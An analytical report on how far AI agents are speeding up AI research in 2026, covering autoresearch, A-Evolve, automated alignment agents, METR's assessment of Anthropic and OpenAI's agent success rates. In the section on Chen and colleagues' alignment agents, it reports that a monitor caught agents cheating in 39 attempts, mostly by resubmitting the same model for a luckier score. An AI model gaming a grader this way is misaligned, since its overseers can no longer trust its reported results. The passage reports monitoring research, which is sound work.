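An AI-written kernel can start saving time on the day engineers install it, but a circuit must first be manufactured. For example, OpenAI began using its o3-mini model on the design of its Jalapeño chip in early 2025. *OpenAI's Jalapeño* (Peddie) reports that the company sent the finished design for manufacturing in November 2025 and that the first chips came online in May 2026. *OpenAI says its 1st custom AI chip surpasses Nvidia systems* (Avcıoğlu, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to start using the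 chips in its data centres by the end of 2026. The wider rollout should follow in 2027, long after o3-mini became obsolete.

In OpenAI's own tests, the finished chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems in the comparison, which left out Nvidia's newest generation. The AI-written circuits probably explain only a small part of this gain, since Jalapeño has a narrower job. It runs trained models, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't design it for training new ones. The chip can make agents that write code or design chips cheaper to run, but OpenAI still depends on hardware from Nvidia and others to train their successors.

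AI apparently shortened the design stage. In Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’*, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, says that going from first circuit code to finished design took nine months instead of the usual 18 to 24. He credits a very talented team as well as the models. Manufacturing, testing and installation then take about another 13 months if OpenAI keeps to its plan, and even a model that wrote perfect circuits in an afternoon would not shorten that time.

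## Agents that improve the training of language models

AlphaEvolve only made Gemini's training cheaper. In 2026 several groups let agents change the network's design, its training data and the training method. Unlike a new scaffold, these changes produce a new model, which may be better at research on the next one.

### A five-minute experiment

The simplest example is autoresearch, which Karpathy released in March 2026. A coding agent works on a program of about 630 lines that trains a small language model. One experiment goes like this:

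1. The agent reads the program and the earlier results, and proposes a change, such as an extra layer in the network.
2. It edits the program.
3. The program trains a new model for five minutes.
4. Separate code, which the agent may not edit, measures how well the new model predicts text it was not trained on.
5. If the score beats the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old version.

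The score is the number of bits per byte,

−(1/*N*) × the sum of log₂ *p* over all tokens in the test text

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the length of the text in bytes (about one per letter in English). Suppose the text is the single token "cats", which has four bytes. A model that gave it a probability of 1/16 needs 4 bits, or 1 bit per byte. A better model that gave it 1/8 scores 0.75. Dividing by bytes keeps the scores comparable when the agent changes how the text is cut into tokens.

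Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes made training 11 per cent faster on a larger but still fairly small model. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, describes the log of a shorter session in which the score improved by 2.82 per cent in ten and a half hours. The biggest single gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments to its weights. In code that skilled researchers had maintained for months, the agent also found a group of weights with no regularisation, a routine restraint that stops a network from fitting its training text too closely.

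Critics pointed out that AI companies have used this kind of automated search for years under the name AutoML. Karpathy replied that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write any code, learn from its previous experiments and look things up online. Both sides have a point. Any AutoML system could have halved the batch size, which only requires trying another value of a known setting. But it would have found the missing regularisation only if someone had already listed regularisation as something to vary.

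Kahn notes that the loop is not recursive, because the agent tunes a much smaller model than the one it runs on. But Karpathy expects every leading AI company to use agents to tune its own models, and calls the remaining work "just engineering".

### The same task for newer models

Anthropic has given successive versions of Claude the same task of making a piece of model-training code run faster. According to *When AI Builds Itself*, a June 2026 post by the company's Favaro and Clark, the speed-up rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A 52-fold speed-up cuts an hour-long run to about 70 seconds.

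The task stayed the same while the model changed, so this is unusually direct evidence that the improver has improved. It doesn't show that Claude caused the improvement, since Anthropic's staff trained the newer models with an unknown amount of help from the older ones.

The size of the speed-up also depends on how slow the code was to begin with. A 52-fold speed-up would shorten a three-month training run to under two days, but AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, working on code that experts had already tuned.

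### Thirty billion parameters

Most public experiments of this kind have used models with around 124 million parameters (weights). In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) ran the loop at Amazon on a 30-billion-parameter version of Nvidia's Nemotron. They automated post-training, the later stages of training, which make a model that can already predict text good at particular tasks. The task was a public competition in which the model has to work out the hidden rule behind a logic puzzle.

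Each round began with eight identical coding agents and a training setup that people had checked. One agent ran the setup unchanged to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the mix of training data. Another agent then summarised the results, and a "meta agent" used the summary to rewrite the instructions for the next round. The meta agent could not edit the rules it worked under. An earlier version was organised like a human team, with separate data, training and evaluation agents that passed unfinished work along. Shi and colleagues attribute its failure partly to unnoticed variations that accumulated until no one could tell which change had helped.

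| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting setup | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The best human entry had 0.87, and the system's 0.86 put it eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, the model's weakest kind, and raised its internal score on them from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the competition score barely changed. Another agent then gave those puzzles less weight in training, which lowered the internal score on them without hurting the competition score. The meta agent concluded that the internal score was no longer a good guide to the competition score. For round 4, it asked for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the competition score.

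Shi and colleagues consider this reversal a discovery, and more important than the final score. The inference was sensible, but under the fixed rules the meta agent already had to treat the competition score as authoritative and watch for a gap between the two scores. No group continued under the old instructions in round 4, so it's unclear how much the new ones contributed to the last 0.01. The system also checked the competition scores after every round, so the 0.86 was not measured on an untouched test.

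The trained Nemotron never replaced the model inside the coding agents, so the loop made Nemotron better at solving puzzles but did not make the agents better at research. Shi and colleagues have since run the system on Nemotron models with 120 and 550 billion parameters. They have no human result to compare these runs with, so they claim only that the system completed the work.

### Training a model to behave better

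Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used a similar loop at Anthropic for alignment, the work of making a model behave as it should. Their agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and trained small open models to correct ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

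For every test, the grader calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

(new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of the fraction of the gap closed over three to five tests. If a method closes half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't do well by neglecting one test. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

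For all ten faults, the top method also helped on another test that the agents did not know about. Using several tests was essential for this, because agents that trained against only one found methods that did not generalise.

Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers in the field for ideas on seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not test and revise an idea, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods and owed part of its lead to luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison either. The result is better read as evidence that agents can try many ideas cheaply, since the model costs about $4 an hour, excluding GPUs, and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

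Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference to their results. The agents didn't need much originality either. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods were versions of one known approach, which is to train the model on its own answers after removing the sycophantic ones.

A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance.

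The last experiment came closest to an AI training its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could write training data but not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of some 2,400 training examples brought the model's score on an automated behaviour audit to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. The early version had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only those ten faults. Sonnet 5 improved the model's behaviour but did not make it more capable.

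### Research without a score

All of these agents could find out within hours or days whether an idea had worked. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without this quick feedback. They took the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and additional money for GPUs. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded it.

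One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a table of data no longer resembles the data a prediction model was given. The agents handled the engineering for both. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the twelve collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

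The papers themselves were bad. On a scale from 1 to 6, the original authors gave one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections. They found the agents' first ideas reasonable, and similar to their own early ones. The trouble began when those ideas ran into difficulties:

- The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five.
- The other agent tried six approaches to detection, dropped them all within 14 hours on the strength of small experiments, and spent the remaining days on a paper arguing that the thing could not be done. One of the reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".
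- AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a new approach.
- Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. This agent spent its money too fast rather than too slowly, but most of the other problems occurred again.

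Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months working on their own answers to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and that they could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Even so, grader bias would have to be very large to explain scores of 1 and 2.

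The result is hard to dismiss because Chen and colleagues used the same model, Opus 4.8, and it beat the human ideas. The difference lies in the task. When there is a reliable score, a bad idea wastes only half an hour, so an agent with ordinary ideas can get far by trying 150 of them. An open question has no such score, so the researcher has to decide which experiment would settle it, and whether a failure means that the idea is wrong or that the test was too weak. Kirgis's agents were poor at these judgements. The A-Evolve system did make one when it stopped relying on its internal score, but it could see from the competition's score that something was wrong.

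Someone also has to choose the measure. Chen and colleagues leave this to people, and propose that humans pick or build the tests, agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find. Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the work at a leading AI company fits that arrangement. Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how far progress depends on open questions, and it's possible that agents could speed it up a great deal without ever writing a decent conference paper. (OpenAI's tests of its models on its own research tasks bear on the same point.)

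### From small runs to large ones

Karpathy's plan for large models is to let agents tune small ones and then try the most promising ideas at larger and larger sizes. This works only if a change that helps a small model also helps a big one.

There are good reasons to doubt these results. A five-minute run favors changes that make a model learn quickly at the start, even if it levels off sooner. Halving the batch size is a suspicious example, because it gives the model more adjustments in the same five minutes, while a run that lasts for months already has plenty. The time limit also ties the results to a particular machine, since a faster GPU processes more text in five minutes. Some of the improvements may also be luck. If an agent tried 700 changes that made no difference, the best of them would still score about three standard deviations above the average.

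Some gains do carry over to larger models. Karpathy's 20 changes also sped up a larger model, so luck can't explain all of them. Chen and colleagues applied their best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvement remained. But they only went from 2 billion parameters to 9 billion, which is still far smaller than the largest models. Neither experiment tested a training run as long as the ones companies use for their products.

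Shi and colleagues instead searched on the large model directly. They estimate, very roughly, that a single trial then costs a thousand times as much as one on the 124-million-parameter model. Karpathy's agent had 700 experiments, while their system had 32 agent sessions in four rounds, with one session in each round reserved for the unchanged setup. Repeating a run to rule out luck costs almost nothing on a small model but means paying for another full run on a large one.

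With so few trials, an agent has to choose well among ideas before testing them, which again takes the judgement that Kirgis and colleagues found missing. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty in alignment, because some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and a half-hour experiment can't reveal them. They suggest training a separate model to predict which experiments are worth running.

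### Five levels of self-improvement

In September 2026, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions published *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which ranks systems by how much of their own improvement they direct. The right-hand column below roughly places the systems discussed here on that scale, based on the description of levels 1 to 5 in CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*.

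| Stage | What the AI does | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Carries out an improvement procedure that engineers designed | Claude on Anthropic's training-code task |
| Next | Chooses how to improve | Autoresearch and the alignment agents, which choose what to change |
| Later | Determines what new information or experience it needs, and adapts after deployment | A-Evolve, in part |
| Level 5 | Keeps refining the methods used to improve AI | None |

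A-Evolve gets partial credit because it revised its own search instructions, but only within fixed rules and for a single competition. All these placements are generous, because the paper requires improvements to last beyond one task and pass to successor systems, and the agents here improved other models without changing themselves. The hyperagents come closer to level 5 in one respect, because they edit their own improvement procedure, but their underlying model is frozen.

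*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that anyone claiming to have reached the top level would need to compare the old and new improvers on equal terms. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that no deployed system has convincingly met Yampolskiy's strict definition of recursive self-improvement.

The Chinese researchers give no timetable, and they concede that the effort is pointless if developing and testing each new model costs more than the improvement is worth.

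### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks experiments like A-Evolve do not bring AI close to recursive self-improvement. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, he calls the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves "nonsense". He points out that programs that refine themselves through feedback have existed for decades, and that it is much harder to build AI that can independently do the research needed for a more powerful successor. To improve recursively, a system would also have to enhance its own training and hardware, and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

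The best reply is that one AI doesn't have to do all of this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes recursive improvement as a process that can run through agents, people, automatic graders and computers together, as long as the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this view mathematically, treating the whole system of AI research and development as what improves. People can keep a large part in that system, provided they evaluate and use the AI's contributions efficiently. On this view, a company already meets Bentley's requirements if its agents improve training code while its engineers order chips and its customers find the faults.

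The reply answers his claim that the idea is nonsense, but it drops the "by themselves" that he was attacking. It also leaves the slow steps in place, and if every cycle has to wait for new chips or months of real use, the loop may run no faster than ordinary product development. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* itself cautions that a larger role for AI in the work doesn't show that each cycle makes the next one more productive. The experiments of 2026 bear mainly on training, one of Bentley's three requirements, and they show agents doing useful training work wherever someone has supplied a good test.

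## Anthropic: how much AI speeds up AI development

The experiments with training agents each covered a single task, so they don't show how much faster a whole company builds models when its researchers use such agents all day. Anthropic has published several relevant figures, and in the second half of 2026 it let outside researchers examine its internal data. The outside researchers concluded that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before and that AI is probably the main reason, but Anthropic removed most of their best evidence from the published version of their findings.

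### What the company's own figures count

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. The share alone is a poor measure of output. It would be 80 per cent if Claude only wrote code that engineers would otherwise have written, but also if engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four times that amount.

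Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Tom's Hardware points out that the company's figures are unaudited and came out days after it filed to go public.

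Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, tried to estimate what eight times as much code would mean for research. If a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, all the standard economic models he uses imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. In a simple model of this type, where coding and all other work matter equally, output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code gives about 2.8 times the output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about the value of a line is doubtful, because Demirer and colleagues found 17 times as much code on GitHub but only 30 per cent more releases.

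In September 2026, Anthropic added an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", with people supervising. The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. The index comes closer to measuring the speed-up than lines of code do, since it covers research as well as programming. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index measures the share of work Claude leads rather than how fast the work gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the company, for example if it took over the easiest quarter and people spent the time saved checking its work.

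### Turning many test scores into one number

To find out whether progress has sped up, one has to measure the models themselves over several years. A single benchmark won't do, because early models score close to zero on a hard one and recent models score close to 100 per cent on an easy one. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

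expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch then looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the known scores.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.15. A model with a capability of 140 would score 18 per cent, one at 150 would score 50 per cent, and one at 160 would score 82 per cent. A model at 170 would score 95 per cent, so the scores of stronger models would barely differ and harder benchmarks are needed to compare them. Two models can be compared without taking the same tests, as long as other models' results connect the tests they did take.

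Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI, which includes models it hasn't released. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by the LessWrong user dprkay, reports that the recent trend on METR's chart of this index is 29 points a year. A speed-up of 1.9 times implies that the earlier trend was about 15 points a year.

### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

METR worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. According to a list quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, METR could see benchmark scores for unreleased models with samples of the tasks, records of how efficient training had become, computing budgets, staff numbers, internal surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it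 considered too sensitive.

METR didn't test the unreleased models itself or ask to, and relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Three of these models matter most for the result, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. For models that were never publicly released, METR could use the day most employees got access. This is arguably the better date, since a model can start helping with its successor as soon as staff have it.

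Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

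These assumptions matter so much because the index has no natural unit. A rise from 15 to 29 points a year means the rate of progress nearly doubled only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index indicates, and each recent point represents only 0.6 times as much progress as an older one, then the 29 points are equivalent to about 17 older points and the speed-up is less than 1.2 times.

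METR's main conclusion therefore rests on the judgement of its staff, who also considered the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Most of those who worked on the project think Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast. Some of the team disagreed.

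The qualifier "well-specified" matters. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Kirgis and colleagues' results fit this warning, since their agents handled the engineering of a research project well but wrote papers that the experts rejected. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more generally that benchmark trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and complains that Anthropic has published less detailed data on its own use than OpenAI has. METR says the index may also understate improvement, because it has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

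Public tests are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Two weeks after the assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's own evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

### One jump or a faster trend

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was a much larger advance than usual. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the model's gain over Claude Opus 4.6 on the index into time horizons and gets 2.86 doublings in two months, which would take the horizon from 12 hours to 87. METR measured only "at least 16 hours", so the 87-hour figure is an extrapolation. One such model could raise the average for the whole year even if progress before and after it continued at the old pace.

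Mowshowitz concedes that a single jump could explain the public models alone, but he thinks the unreleased ones rule it out because they continue the steeper trend. METR also considers a lasting change more plausible than a single jump now that it has seen the unreleased models. dprkay, who redrew METR's chart in several ways, found that a jump at Mythos also fits quite well if the trend afterwards is 1.63 times as steep as before. This seems a sensible middle position. The lasting speed-up would be smaller than 1.9 but still substantial, though the estimate depends on just a few models from a few months.

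The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist raises a more serious challenge, accepting the faster trend but doubting the explanation. In a comment on the assessment, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the ordinary ECI also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused that change. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, but theirs looks much the same, with a steady trend before it and a steeper, equally steady one after it.

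Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. If AI research assistants had added a second speed-up on top of the one from reasoning training, we might expect the industry's best models to be improving at four times the old rate by now, and they aren't.

METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and it lists an unusually slow period at Anthropic before then as one reason its estimate may be too high. It disagrees with nostalgebraist about why progress was still fast a year later. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

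### How much of it is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI. This estimate is subjective and highly uncertain, and Anthropic's staff have no consensus on the number.

If Anthropic's old rate of progress was 1 and its present rate is 2, AI accounts for 0.8 of the 1-point increase. Without AI, the rate would be 1.2. On this simple reading, AI makes the company about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2), which is less than a doubling.

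According to Brinsa, one researcher interviewed said that staff now try far more ideas, including experiments that once didn't seem worth a day or two of programming, but another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Both can be true in different teams, and 15 interviews are too few to show how common either experience is at a company of this size.

A doubling would have surprised most people who study the question. METR itself writes that one would not expect a marked acceleration without a large increase in some input to research, because good ideas get harder to find and progress also depends on compute. According to Mowshowitz, the AI risk researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. The surprise is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but also some reason to take METR seriously, since its evaluators changed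 their minds after seeing the data.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's employees voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much AI helps them. In October, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work, double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, and its own research supports this. In its early-2025 experiment, AI tools made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. The 16 programmers carried out 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Beforehand, they expected AI to shorten the work by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they still believed it had shortened it by 20 per cent. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is weak evidence about 2026. The programmers' misjudgement is still relevant, because they got even the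 direction of the effect wrong straight after doing the work.

Survey estimates also depend on what people are asked to estimate. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median estimates were that AI had made participants' work 3 times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR measured value. The estimates of speed and value can both be right, because people use AI for many tasks they would not otherwise have considered worth doing. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse answer options and a framing that might influence the replies.

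Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* offers a strict test for such claims. If AI makes a company's technical staff four times as productive, the company should be equally happy with no AI and technical employees who each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Its author considered a gain of this size very unlikely with the Mythos model. On the same test, a factor of 12 would mean that researchers do a year of work every month.

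Even if the figure for individuals is correct, the speedup for the company would be much smaller. For example, an experiment might need two days of programming and then a five-day training run. If AI makes the programming 12 times as fast, it takes four hours, and the whole experiment takes a little over five days instead of seven, which is 1.35 times as fast. Researchers can make up some of the difference by running more experiments at the same time, if they have enough chips.

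So the 12 and the 2 don't contradict each other. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers would need an uplift of roughly 10 for overall progress to double. The match doesn't count as confirmation, though, because her calculation starts from METR's estimate and depends on her assumptions about research, while the other number comes from an emoji poll.

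### Bottlenecks and work without people

METR also looked for anything that might stop the improvement within the next 12 months. It considered the supply of new algorithmic ideas, compute for training and experiments, and data, and found no evidence of a serious bottleneck in any of them. It therefore warned of a significant risk that progress will accelerate further.

This is one of the weaker findings. METR revised its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view. The analysis of individual bottlenecks is largely redacted. A company may also not see an obstacle until it reaches it, so a lack of warning signs is weaker evidence than it seems that no obstacles lie ahead.

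People still do the research, with AI as an assistant. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions by AI explain little of the speed-up, although they described early signs of them in some parts of model training and expect them to play a larger role soon. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, says METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. This qualifies the 26 per cent figure, because Claude can lead many tasks but apparently few of those that most affect the quality of the next model.

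### The company's earlier statements

METR's conclusion seems at odds with what Anthropic had told the public. In its August 2026 risk report, the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic had also become less sure of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. The report's private version gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in that version.

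A month later, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, still found no sustained doubling in the speed of AI development due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, it put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more.

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Significant, but below 2 |
| August risk report, private version | Just below 2, plausibly more |
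| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from the index | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (possibly 1.3 or 3) |

The figures disagree less than the headlines suggest. METR's is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. A figure of 1.9 is compatible with "at least 1.5". The September card was also about acceleration due to AI, whereas METR's factor of 2 includes every cause. If AI's share is 80 per cent, as METR guesses, the part due to AI is about 1.7, and the card's conclusion would still hold.

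That doesn't excuse the wording in August. A reader who learns that research is "not yet" twice as fast will not guess that the company's private estimate was almost exactly 2. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic made a doubling part of its safety rules. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

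### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only that Anthropic had removed material and whether a conclusion depended on it. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that the redacted evidence can be interpreted in several ways.

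McCandlish replied on the day of publication, in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up research by an amount that is hard to determine. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive, and that publishing it could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

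The second reason is fair if the details include methods that competitors could copy. It is less convincing for evidence that would reveal only how fast Anthropic is moving. The redactions sometimes hide what kind of evidence is missing, so outsiders cannot judge how much of it is of each kind.

Anthropic's interests are also mixed. The company planned to go public later that November, in what could be the largest share offering ever, and investors might well pay more for a developer whose progress has doubled. But the finding also brought it closer to its own safety threshold, just after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to slow down. METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. It set its own methods and reached its own conclusions, but it relied on Anthropic for all the data, which is a weakness.

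McCandlish promised that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its safety policy. The company has also agreed to more open outside review, which he describes as separate from this assessment. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may publish without prior approval, and the company can redact only limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. This leaves Anthropic much less room to hide evidence, although some causes of the speed-up may lie in the architectural details it can redact.

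## OpenAI: which research tasks agents can do alone

METR's assessment of Anthropic puts a number on the whole company but gives little detail about what its agents do all day. OpenAI has published more about the individual tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post of 6 September subtitled *The view inside OpenAI*, described how often coding agents succeed at the work that its researchers give them. The company followed it on 18 November with a longer report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, this time subtitled *The jagged frontier*. It gives these success rates for agents working on their own:

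| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, but they still failed most tasks of either length.

### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI looks at sessions in which its research staff used coding agents for ordinary work, so nobody designed the tasks as a test or checked that they had a clear answer. "Researcher" covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

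According to the September post, an AI agent called an "agentic classifier" judged whether each task had succeeded. Difficulty was based on an estimate of how long a person would have taken, whereas METR used measured times. OpenAI left out all tasks whose outcome the classifier labeled uncertain, and any chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out the unclear cases could change the success rate a lot. If 30 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 35 clearly failed and 35 were unclear, the success rate among the clear cases would be 46 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30 to 65 per cent.

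The September post also counted a task as successful even if a person had helped. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. The November report uses a stricter standard, counting only tasks that agents completed on their own. Naam also notes that OpenAI updated its method between the two reports, so it would be a mistake to combine the two series. The rise from March to October comes from the November report alone.

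Even within that report, part of the rise may come from a change in what people delegate, as OpenAI warns. Suppose agents succeed at 79 per cent of one kind of task and 25 per cent of another. If the easy kind grows from a tenth of the work to half of it, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 52 per cent, although the agents haven't improved. This is a realistic worry because the September post reported notable growth between January and August in technical help and the monitoring of training runs, the two kinds of task at which agents do best. Sorting tasks by length removes only some of the problem. If researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder problems of the same length, the success rate could also understate the agents' improvement.

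### Good at watching, bad at building

The success rates differ more between kinds of work than between March and October. The table combines figures from OpenAI with two from a Russian report on the study, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
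| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that serves trained models to users | 25% |

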